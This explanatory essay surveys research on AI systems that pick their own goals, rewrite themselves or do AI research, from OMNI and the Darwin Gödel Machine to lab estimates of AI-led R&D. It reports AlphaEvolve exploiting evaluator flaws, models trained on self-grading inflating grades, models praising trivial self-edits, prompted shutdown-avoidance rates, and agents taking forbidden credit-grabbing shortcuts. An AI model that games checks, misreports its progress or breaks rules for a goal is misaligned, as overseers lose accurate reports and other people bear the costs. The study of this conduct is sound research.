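Researchers have since made learning progress practical to measure. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) credit Kanitscheider and colleagues (2021) with showing that it can reliably guide the choice of tasks, even in hard, large-scale problems. Using learning progress helps with noise, but there are also endless tasks an agent can learn that aren't worth learning. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways.

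### Borrowing people's sense of what is interesting

It's hard to write a formula for what is interesting. If the formula rewards novelty, for example, an agent can score well by producing many trivial things that differ only on the surface. Zhang and colleagues' system, OMNI, instead uses a language model to judge what is interesting, since such models have learned from a great deal of writing about what people find interesting or boring.

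OMNI regularly tests the agent and keeps two averages of its success rate on each task. One average changes quickly and the other slowly, so a gap between them shows that the agent is getting better or worse. OMNI gives more weight to tasks with a larger gap. It then gives the language model a list of what the agent already does well and prompts it to pick out the other tasks people would find interesting. OMNI divides the weight of each task classed as boring by 1,000 and picks the next task at random according to the weights.

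Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the building game Minecraft. They used 15 tasks that they considered interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe, 90 boring ones, such as collecting a certain number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent would always fail. If the agent were making equal progress on all the interesting and boring tasks, a rule based only on progress would give the interesting ones about 14% of the training, while OMNI's adjustment would raise their share to over 99%.

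| How the next task was chosen | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and interest (OMNI) | 82 | 14 |

A task counted as learned once the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. OMNI's agent also learned more of the boring tasks, although it hardly practised them. This is presumably because an agent that often needs wood for a pickaxe also gets good at tasks like collecting six pieces of wood.

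The researchers decided which tasks were interesting and told the language model that the goal was to learn as many "interestingly different" skills as possible. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can recognise what people find interesting, but it doesn't show that the model would pursue those things itself.

In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 invent tasks for an agent in a simulated kitchen and write code to check whether the agent had done them. The successor system in *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) also compares each new task with the most similar ones in its archive before accepting it. It includes this check because judging an idea is often easier for a model than coming up with a good one.

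### Looking for surprises

In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) doubted that interestingness is precise enough to guide research, because even scientists often disagree about what is interesting. Their system instead looks for results that change a language model's estimate of how likely a hypothesis is to be true. A person supplies a dataset but no research question, and the system chooses what to investigate.

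It builds a tree in which each hypothesis grows out of earlier ones. At each step it chooses a branch to extend using the following score:

$$UCT(H) = \frac{\text{surprises found in the branch}}{N(H)} + C\sqrt{\frac{2\log N(H_{\text{parent}})}{N(H)}}$$

Here $N(H)$ is how many times the system has visited the branch that starts with hypothesis $H$, $H_{\text{parent}}$ is the hypothesis that $H$ grew out of, and $C$ sets how strongly the system favours exploration. The first term is higher for branches that have produced many surprises, and the second is higher for branches the system has hardly tried. A language model then proposes a new hypothesis, writes code to test it on the data and analyses the result.

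To measure surprise, the system prompts the model up to 30 times to judge whether the hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the result. It turns the answers from each stage into a probability distribution, and the distance between the two distributions is called Bayesian surprise. A result counts as surprising only if it also moves the model's average belief to or across 50%.

For example, suppose the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30 beforehand, for an average belief of 78%. If it answers "true" only three times after seeing the result, the average falls to 45% and the result counts as a surprise. If it answers "true" ten times, the average falls only to 56%, so the result doesn't count even though most of the answers are now "false". This happens because the formula weights the earlier and later answers equally. If all 30 answers were "true" beforehand, all 30 would have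 to become "false" for the result to count. The rule therefore makes it easiest to find surprises about things the model was unsure of, and could miss evidence against its firmest beliefs.

Agarwal and colleagues gave AutoDiscovery 500 hypotheses to test on each of 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics. It found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods using the same model and the same measure of surprise. The researchers also asked people with advanced degrees in science and related subjects to judge hypotheses from four of the datasets. About 67% of the hypotheses that AutoDiscovery identified as surprising also surprised these judges. When the system instead asked the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, the figures were 11%, 15% and 21% respectively.

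A surprising result can still be false. If 500 false hypotheses each had a 5% chance of passing a statistical test by chance, about 25 would pass, and a system that looks for surprises would be especially likely to pick out those 25. Agarwal and colleagues checked a sample of experiments and found that about 98% were valid and correctly carried out, but this doesn't show that the findings would hold up in new data. They were cautious about using such systems without safeguards and peer review.

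AutoDiscovery comes closer than most systems to choosing its own questions. But its designers chose surprise as its reward, and the instructions for the part that proposes experiments begin "You are a curious researcher".

### Searching for a higher score

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, lets its users decide what is worth discovering. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user describes a problem and supplies a simple program to start from, and normally also an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each program. A language model alters some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the next round starts from the best of them.

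*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One kind of problem is to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without making any triangles or four-sided loops. A traditional search program would start with a random arrangement and keep adding or removing lines. AlphaEvolve usually revises the search program itself. It might give each version 100 seconds to improve on the best arrangement so far, so one slow request to the language model can lead to a fast search through millions of arrangements. Programs that search widely tend to do well at first, and those that make small adjustments tend to do well later.

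AlphaEvolve matched the best known results for most of the problems and improved on them for several. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, but the results depended heavily on what people told the system. In one case, it made little progress in searching for small sets of points with a certain geometric property until Georgiev and colleagues told it that much smaller sets were possible. Then it soon found them. It also did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

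The choice of score matters too. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. A score that counts touching cylinders gives no credit for moving two of them closer together if they still don't touch, so Georgiev and colleagues used one based on distances, which worked better. They also described a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the evaluator. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only certain points, a program can get a high score with a function that is negative between them. The Eurisko heuristic that took credit for other discoveries exploited a similar flaw, but in a system for assigning credit instead of a single test.

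*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, so they were doing much of the work of deciding what to invent. People also chose to use AlphaEvolve on the practical problems listed in *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), including data centre scheduling, circuit design and faster matrix multiplication. Training a neural network requires a lot of matrix multiplication, so AlphaEvolve has worked on inventions that could help people build its successor. Its score for a faster multiplication program does not depend on whether anyone uses the program to train an AI.

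A search that keeps only the highest scores can get stuck with many similar programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve can avoid this by evolving several groups of programs separately or by keeping good programs of different kinds, such as short and long ones. Georgiev and colleagues also found that adding a cheaper, weaker language model sometimes improved the results, possibly because it produced different ideas. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) also uses separate groups and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

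### Keeping versions that do worse

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of search to its own code. It is a coding agent made up of a language model and the software that gives the model tools and instructions. It can edit the software but not the model. The Gödel machine of 2003 had to prove that a rewrite was worthwhile, but this system makes a change and then tests it.

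The search starts with an archive of one agent. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive. That agent studies its own failures on a programming test, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent then takes the test. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Every agent in the archive has some chance of becoming a parent. That chance is higher for agents with higher scores and lower for agents that already have many offspring. In a simplified version of this rule, the system would divide each agent's score by one more than its number of offspring. An agent that scores 50% and has nine offspring would get 5, while one that scores 40% and has one would get 20, so the system would be four times as likely to pick the weaker agent.

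After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Newer models have long since passed these scores. The system's improvements included better ways to view and edit files, and making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. These improvements also helped a model that the search hadn't used. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original software solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench problems and the improved software solved 59.5%.

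Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so later agents' gains didn't help with further improvements, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent and had more trouble recovering from a bad change. In the full version, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents. A system that discarded every agent that scored lower than its parent would have missed this route to its best design.

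This is good evidence that an inventor who can't predict which ideas will lead to useful results should keep some that look worse at first. A superintelligence might predict this better than a 2025 coding agent, and so have less need for a large archive. But if its projects were also much harder, it might need one just as much.

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change the rule for choosing parents or the test that scored them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes more recent systems, such as Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and reports that this has led to gains in several fields. This is a considerable advance on Eurisko, whose changes to its own control code always caused bugs.

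### Ranking ideas by debate

Many scientific ideas can't be tested quickly. It can take months to find out whether a drug works, so a system can't score thousands of candidates the way AlphaEvolve does. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist, which uses debates between language models to judge which ideas are better.

A scientist first describes a research goal and any constraints. One part of the system reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, and another reviews them. A third compares the hypotheses in pairs, often by simulating a scientific debate, and updates their Elo ratings. Chess players have ratings of this kind, which go up when they win and down when they lose. In the usual chess formula, a player with rating $R_A$ has an expected score against one with rating $R_B$ of

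$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%. Other parts of Co-Scientist improve or combine hypotheses and analyse what the winners have in common, and the tournament continues with the new versions.

Across 203 research goals, the ratings kept rising as the system spent more time. But a higher rating only means that a hypothesis wins more of these debates, and Gottweis and colleagues noted that the ratings aren't based on any independent measure of truth. So they asked experts to rank Co-Scientist's answers against those of three language models on 11 goals. Co-Scientist did best, with an average rank of 2.36 (1 is best, 4 is worst), but this is only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

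The laboratory tests are more informative. Gottweis and colleagues used the system to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists chose five candidates from its 30 highest-ranked ideas, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells. Gottweis and colleagues then asked the system for drugs that nobody had tested against this disease, and experts chose three of its suggestions. One of these, KIRA6, inhibited one type of leukaemia cell at one-eighteenth of the concentration needed to inhibit non-leukaemia cells. Two other types of leukaemia cell were less sensitive to it than the non-leukaemia cells. The drug may therefore work against only some types of leukaemia cell, and it still has to be shown to work in patients.

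In another test, researchers asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but hadn't published it. In two days, the system produced a top hypothesis that matched their discovery. This is impressive, though the researchers gave it a question they knew was worth asking and had a good answer.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that a tournament like this is usually just one model grading another. If both models make the same mistake, more debate may only make it more persuasive. More recent systems add information from experiments. *EvoScientist* (2026) describes one that keeps a record of which directions have succeeded or failed, then ranks new ideas by novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity. The biology system in *CytoCoScientist* (2026) also uses a tournament, but when the evidence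 can't distinguish between two explanations, it proposes an experiment that could.

### Search rules and motives

Suppose all five of these systems worked for a company that makes batteries. They would probably recommend different projects.

| System | What it looks for | Likely choice | What people supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OMNI | Learning progress on tasks that interest people | A new type of battery that it is just learning to make | The setting, and instructions to find interesting tasks |
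| AutoDiscovery | Results that change a model's beliefs | An analysis that might overturn an accepted idea about batteries | The data and the measure of surprise |
| AlphaEvolve | A high score | A better version of the best battery so far | The problem and usually the evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A high score and few offspring | Sometimes a weaker design that nobody has developed | The test and the rule for choosing parents |
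| Co-Scientist | Success in debates | The proposal with the best arguments | The research goal and the criteria |

Giving all five systems a more intelligent language model wouldn't necessarily make them look for the same things. AutoDiscovery would still look for surprises and AlphaEvolve for a higher score. To predict what a superintelligence would invent, we would need to know what it counts as success and how it searches.

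These systems also provide little evidence about whether a machine would want to invent if nobody had designed it to. AutoDiscovery searches for surprises because Agarwal and colleagues made surprise its reward. Similarly, if a company pays its engineers for every patent, we can't conclude from their patents that they enjoy inventing.

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some indirect evidence for Omohundro's argument that exploration and self-improvement can be useful for achieving another goal. Its restricted versions did worse, so an agent that cared only about its programming score would have had a reason to keep a varied archive and use improved agents to make further improvements. But Zhang and colleagues built both into the system, so the experiment couldn't show whether an agent would adopt them on its own.

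A motive that engineers build in could also become the machine's own if training made it last. This is most plausible for the game-playing agents of Pathak, Burda and colleagues, because the curiosity reward shaped the networks that chose their actions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, the language model never changes, and the rule that favours less explored agents is in a separate program. AutoDiscovery's preference for surprises is also outside the language model, in the program that runs the search. Without that program, the same language model would have no surprise score to raise and could go back to answering ordinary questions.

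## Experiments in which language models may change themselves or choose their own goals

In AutoDiscovery and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a separate program chose what to pursue and the language model carried it out. Several researchers have since let the language model choose, either by allowing it to rewrite its own instructions or by giving it no task.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

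In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models write their own system prompts. A system prompt is text that a model reads before a conversation and that describes how it should behave. Each run started with an empty prompt. The model could draft a new one, test it by talking to a copy of itself that used the draft, and then adopt or discard the draft. When it adopted a draft, it left a message for the model that would run under the new prompt, and that model went through the same steps. The model could end the run at any point by declaring that no further change was worthwhile. Otherwise the run normally ended after 20 versions.

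Stroganov used three instructions. One told the model that it had no assigned goal and could do whatever it liked with the tools, or nothing. Another asked it to make itself happier. The third asked it to create a better version of itself and let it decide what "better" meant. Each model ran three times under each instruction, for a total of 54 runs. The model chose to stop in 31 of them.

| Model | Stopped, no goal | Stopped, told to be happier | Stopped, told to be better | Drafts rejected |
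| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4% |
| All models | 15 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 30% |

Stroganov concluded that the choice of model mattered more than the instruction. The two Claude models stopped in all 18 of their runs, and within four versions in 15 of them. But the instruction mattered a great deal for the other four models, which stopped in 9 of 12 runs when they had no goal and in only 1 of 12 when told to improve. The simplest explanation is that these models kept rewriting themselves because Stroganov asked them to.

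GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs. Stroganov let one of the others continue to 101 versions, and it still hadn't stopped. The model received the request for a better version again after every change, so it may have continued only because it was asked to, rather than from any drive to improve itself.

The runs without a goal come closest to testing whether the model has a motive of its own. In all 18, the model produced at least one new prompt, although the instructions allowed it to do nothing. This is weak evidence of a wish to improve, because the only tools were for writing, testing and adopting prompts, and the model may have used them just because they were there.

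Stopping is also weak evidence that a model has no wish to improve. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tested its prompt in 19 situations, reported that it couldn't find any clear failures, and stopped. An agent that maximises expected utility would also stop when it expected no further gain. The models also had no later work that would benefit from an improvement, so they were like the agent in the production example with no days left. The argument that most goals favour self-improvement doesn't cover such an agent.

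The experiment has other limits. The models could change their prompts but not their code or learned parameters, so they had less freedom than the coding agents that edit their own software. Each model had three runs under each instruction, so one different outcome would change its rate by 33 percentage points. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

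Stroganov also looked at which values the models wrote into their prompts. For every model, curiosity, honesty and clarity each appeared in most runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when told to make itself happier, cut a 269-word prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Stroganov didn't check whether models with "curiosity" in their prompts investigated anything more thoroughly, so these results don't show that the models were really curious. The rewriting doesn't seem to have produced these values. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without letting them rewrite themselves, each model's answers resembled its own final prompts more than the other models' answers did.

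### Whether the new versions were better

A machine that wants to improve itself also has to recognise which of its changes are improvements. In several runs, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote questions about whether it was improving things or "rearranging deck chairs". It rejected 72% of its drafts, while GPT-4o rejected only 4%. In one change, GPT-4o kept the structure of its prompt and swapped adjectives, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced", then described the result as a "remarkable evolution". Grok-4 added the words "health literacy" to a list and called this a genuine step forward.

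Models that rejected more drafts tended to stop more often, but the correlation was weak. Gemini-3 Pro rejected 44% of its drafts and stopped in two of nine runs, while Grok-4 rejected 18% and stopped in six.

Stroganov tested whether the changes were real improvements, using a sample from the runs in which models were trying to become better. For each change, the model answered one of its own test questions twice, once under the old prompt and once under the new one. The same model, running under the old prompt, then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. It judged each pair in both orders, and Stroganov counted a preference only if it picked the same answer both times. Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available for this test.

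| Model | New version better | Old version better | No consistent preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-5.1 mostly made itself worse by its own standards. Its prompts grew to about 2,400 words, and the judge often preferred the shorter, more focused answers that GPT-5.1 had given under the earlier prompt. The Claude models did best, but nearly all their successes came from the first prompt they wrote, which the test compared with having no prompt. In the six comparisons of their later changes, the new version won two, lost two and made no consistent difference in the other two. These results give some support to their decision to stop early.

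GPT-4o's result is harder to interpret. If the judge had chosen at random each time between two equally good answers, it would have picked the same answer in both orders about half the time, and the chance of 20 inconsistent verdicts in a row would have been about one in a million. GPT-4o must therefore have been choosing largely by position, for example by always preferring the first answer, and a judge like that could miss a real but modest improvement. GPT-4o couldn't detect any benefit from its changes, but other people or models might have. Stroganov acknowledged that the test had no outside standard.

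Stroganov searched 631 of the models' explanations and notes and found none in which a model suggested that an apparent improvement in its own tests might be due to chance, or repeated a test to find out. A language model can answer the same question well once and badly the next time, so a single conversation is poor evidence that a new prompt is better.

The models in this experiment gained nothing by judging themselves generously. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied what happens when they do. Wireheading means raising a reward by interfering with how someone measures it, instead of by doing the task. Suppose an agent gives itself a grade between 0 and 1 and receives the grade as its reward, and that honest work would earn at most $r$ in each round. Let $a_w$ be the action of giving itself a perfect grade and $a$ any honest action.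 Africa and Ting proved that

$$Q(s, a_w) - Q(s, a) \ge 1 - r$$

where $Q$ is the total reward the agent can expect after taking an action in situation $s$. The reason is that the agent can give itself perfect grades in all the later rounds whatever it does now, so honesty only costs it reward in the present round. If honest work earns at most 0.2, a perfect grade is better by at least 0.8.

Africa and Ting then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge the sentiment of film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one version, the model's reward was the grade it gave itself. In another, it still graded itself, but its reward depended only on how well it had done the task. When Llama's reward was its own grade, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader and no self-grading, reward and accuracy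 were both about 0.20.

Some of this inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On summaries, the grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on the reward, compared with about 0.92 when they determined it. The gap was much smaller for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Cheating also didn't always replace doing the task, since Mistral got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

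These models resemble Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic chess agent, which preferred a perfect score to better chess. But a fixed training rule produced their behavior by strengthening whatever had earned more reward, and high grades earned more than good summaries. The models didn't look ahead and choose to cheat, so the experiment is better evidence about what training can produce than about what a model would choose. If a company trained an AI to improve itself and rewarded it based on its own progress reports, the AI might get much better at writing favorable reports without improving at anything else. Larger models might resist learning to cheat, or they might find subtler ways to do it.

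### Agents with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told agents that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles a run. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, which it received at the start of the next. It could store memories and send messages to a human operator, but it couldn't run code or do anything in the outside world.

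The 18 runs fell into three groups. In seven, the agent set itself a project and worked on it until the end. In four, it ran experiments on its own behavior. One Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by writing to the operator, but it read its memories first and then tried to work out why. In the remaining seven runs, the agent philosophized about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in all six of their runs, Claude Opus 4.1 philosophized in all three of its runs, and Grok 4 did something different each time.

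Without being asked, one o3 agent came close to inventing something. It began by recalling what it knew about ant colonies and a family of search methods that imitate them. Ants leave a scent on good routes, and these methods use numbers to mark good routes in the same way. The agent suggested adding a second, repellent scent to mark routes to avoid. It wrote out the method in detail, analysed a simple case with two routes, and wrote a program to test whether the repellent would keep a learning agent away from hazards. It couldn't run the program, so it went through the code step by step and found four mistakes. We can't tell from the run whether the method works.

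None of the 18 agents asked for more capabilities or complained about its tools. The agents writing philosophy had little use for more capabilities, but the o3 agent would have benefited from running its program and could have asked the operator for a way to do so. Its failure to ask is weak evidence against the idea that an AI will seek whatever would help with its current goal. However, ten cycles is a short time, and the agent may have assumed its tools couldn't be changed.

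A smaller model chose less imaginative tasks. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a model with about four billion parameters the ability to set its own tasks, run code, and read and write files that lasted from one run to the next. Without supervision, it wrote standard programming exercises: a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a converter between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and several programs that check for perfect or square numbers. It sometimes repeated a task because it had not recorded that the task was finished. When people asked for something more novel, it complied in the next run, but it didn't save the advice and soon returned to the same kinds of tasks.

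This agent could read its own source code. When Nachkov and colleagues described the code as a program that models an agent, the agent could answer questions about it. But when they asked the agent about itself, it didn't seem to realise that the code was its own. Such an agent might rewrite the file if told to, but it would have no reason to see the change as an improvement to itself. Omohundro's argument for self-improvement assumes that a system can tell which part of the world is itself.

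Newer and larger models do more when they can choose what to do. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models tools for running commands and searching the web, and told them to do whatever they liked for up to ten turns. More capable models used more tools and covered more topics in a session. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. When the same models could only write, they behaved much more alike. A language model that labelled their 400 essays called 84% of them "contemplative", and the most common subject was memory.

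### Which tasks models choose

Observing a model's free time shows what it does first but not how it ranks the alternatives, so Wang and colleagues also made the models choose between pairs of tasks. The models had to start work on whatever they chose, so their choices had consequences, unlike answers to a survey. Peter Salib, who had argued that AI won't want to improve itself, helped supervise the project.

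In one test, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task. They picked the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as alphabetizing words, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, even when the amount of text they had to write was the same. This difference was larger in more capable models. In another test, the models had to choose between tasks from different industries. They tended to prefer professional, scientific and technical services and to avoid real estate.

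The models also liked questions that would prompt the kind of writing they do in their free time. Wang and colleagues had a language model compose these questions by working backwards from the free-time essays. Nearly every model preferred them to all nine kinds of question that people had posted on Quora. This may be partly because the models favoured well-written questions in general.

Wang and colleagues looked for circular preferences like those of Omohundro's driver, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. More capable models showed such cycles less often when choosing questions. The evidence for work tasks was much weaker. Some weaker models often chose whichever option came first, or whichever came second, and when Wang and colleagues excluded the models that did this most, the remaining trend could easily have been due to chance.

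AI companies have started running similar tests. Anthropic tested the task preferences of Claude Mythos Preview for the welfare assessment in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of the results, the model chose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 made-up ones. Difficulty predicted its choices better than it predicted those of any other model tested. Mythos Preview was also the first to show a statistically significant preference for tasks with more agency, meaning complex work that leaves room to explore.

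A preference for difficult, open-ended work could affect what a machine invents. If two projects were equally useful to its users, it might choose the harder one, and over many such choices its research would shift towards hard problems. But none of these tests offered the models a chance to become more capable, so they don't show whether a model that prefers difficult work would also want to improve itself.

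### Imitation, wording, awareness of the test, or a real disposition

Language models learn from human writing, so they may just be imitating characters in it. Szeider thought this was the most plausible explanation for the philosophising. Stories about computers that wonder what they are have long been popular, and a prompt that tells an AI it is alone and free is a natural way to start one. Imitation would also explain the calculators and leap year checkers, which are common in the text models learn from.

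Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't explain everything. Companies want models to do tedious work and often reward them for it, so an aversion to tedium is an odd result. This is a good reason to think nobody intended the aversion. But a model could have picked it up from the great deal people have written about disliking boring work. One could check this by comparing the finished models with versions that had only learned to predict text, which Wang and colleagues didn't have access to.

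A disposition learned by imitation can still be real. People acquire many of their interests by copying others, and we don't usually say that a pianist who learned to love music from her mother is only imitating that love. The important test is whether the interest keeps guiding choices when the surroundings change, especially when someone rewords the prompt.

The wording of a prompt can greatly change how often a model shows instrumental goals, such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself or hiding what it does. InstrumentalEval, which Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025, tests for such goals with 76 tasks, though it has no category for self-improvement or curiosity. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added a short passage to the end of each task. One version of the Qwen3 model showed instrumental goals in 82% of its answers when the passage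 stressed finishing the job without interruption, and in 3% when the passage instructed it to be transparent and accept being overruled. Because both passages steered the model hard in one direction, neither figure measures its default behavior.

Training can also change the result, even when the wording stays the same. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested one model on the same tasks at 16 stages of its later training, which mostly rewarded correct answers that a program could check. The rate of instrumental answers rose from 25% to 46% and then fell to 12%. Two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at the peak, so the 46% figure is especially doubtful. Still, the model didn't simply become more inclined towards instrumental goals as training continued.

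Even in the experiments without a task, the instructions encouraged exploration. Szeider's prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and said that it must choose what to explore. Nachkov and colleagues told their agent to be curious, and found that without such encouragement it didn't look around its files at all. Stroganov's instruction set no goal, but suggested exploring different versions of oneself as one possible activity. When a model in these experiments writes about exploration, it may just be following the prompt.

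The models could often tell they were in an experiment. Stroganov told them so in the instructions that asked a model to be happier or better. One of Szeider's Claude agents remarked in its first cycle that it was both the experiment and the experimenter. A model that expects researchers to read its work has a reason to write about honesty and to avoid asking for more power, whatever it would do unobserved. Training may have the same effect. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz thought that Claude Opus 4.7 answered questions about its own welfare as if it had been trained in how to answer them.

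A model's awareness that it is being tested could easily explain the absence of sinister goals in Stroganov's prompts, but it is less obvious why a model trying to impress researchers would draw the Mandelbrot set or avoid real estate. Wang and colleagues similarly noted that most of the choices in their experiment had no answer that looked right.

The best evidence for real dispositions is that different models respond differently to the same words. With identical instructions and tools, Claude Opus 4.5 always stopped and GPT-4o hardly ever did. Szeider's agents also differed by model, although Szeider had set most of them to choose their words with very little randomness, which probably made repeated runs more alike. These differences would matter to anyone who let such a model run unattended, whatever caused them. But Claude seems disposed to stop when it finds nothing wrong, and a model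 could have that habit of judgement whether it had a strong wish to improve or none at all.

Researchers can test whether a model does something because it is useful by changing only how useful it is. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) did this with ten models and seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent could keep a computing service running by taking credits from another team. The agents took a shortcut in only 5.1% of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those runs. When the rules forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the official procedure was blocked, they took the shortcut in 37 of 210.

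When the shortcut was allowed, the agents took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and about 0.5% if it didn't. Its usefulness therefore affected their behavior, as the argument for instrumental goals predicts, though most agents didn't take it in most runs. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. In fewer than 1% of runs, the agents said clearly that they might be in a test, though Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues couldn't rule out that they suspected it more often.

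Researchers could test the motive for self-improvement in the same way. Suppose a model has to complete either ten similar tasks or 1,000, and may first spend some of its time rewriting its own prompt. If it improves itself because doing so helps with the tasks, it should spend longer on the prompt when it has 1,000 of them. If it spends just as long when it has ten, or when the new prompt will never be used, then habit or the wording of the instructions is a better explanation. Stroganov's models all had no tasks ahead of them, yet they wrote 690 prompts.

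## AI systems that now do AI research, and who sets their aims

Unlike Stroganov's models, which had nothing to do once they had rewritten their prompts, models inside AI companies have plenty of work, and much of it is building better models. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. If this went far enough, an AI system would design and develop its own successor with no human help. Anthropic calls this recursive self-improvement and said it had not yet reached it.

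These systems clearly help to improve AI. Whether they want to is harder to tell, because people ask them to do it all day.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with figures on how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

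A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how people and AI carry out these tasks. A separate Claude model then rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" is the level just below full autonomy, at which Claude does most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of it.

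The index gives more weight to tasks that take people longer, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If Claude led 100 jobs that would each take a person an hour, and people led one job that took 300 hours, the index would be 25%. Deciding what the next model should be good at might take a few people an afternoon, so it would hardly affect the index, although much of the other work depends on it. Claude also rates its own contribution, which may bias the ratings. A constant bias would distort the 26% more than it would distort the rise since February.

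OpenAI measures how often its agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. Its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), compared March with October. According to The Rundown AI, the agents' estimated success rate without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

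The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise in the success rate may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents succeed at 80% of the easier two-to-four-hour tasks and 20% of the harder ones. If the easier tasks went from 5% of the total to 43%, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

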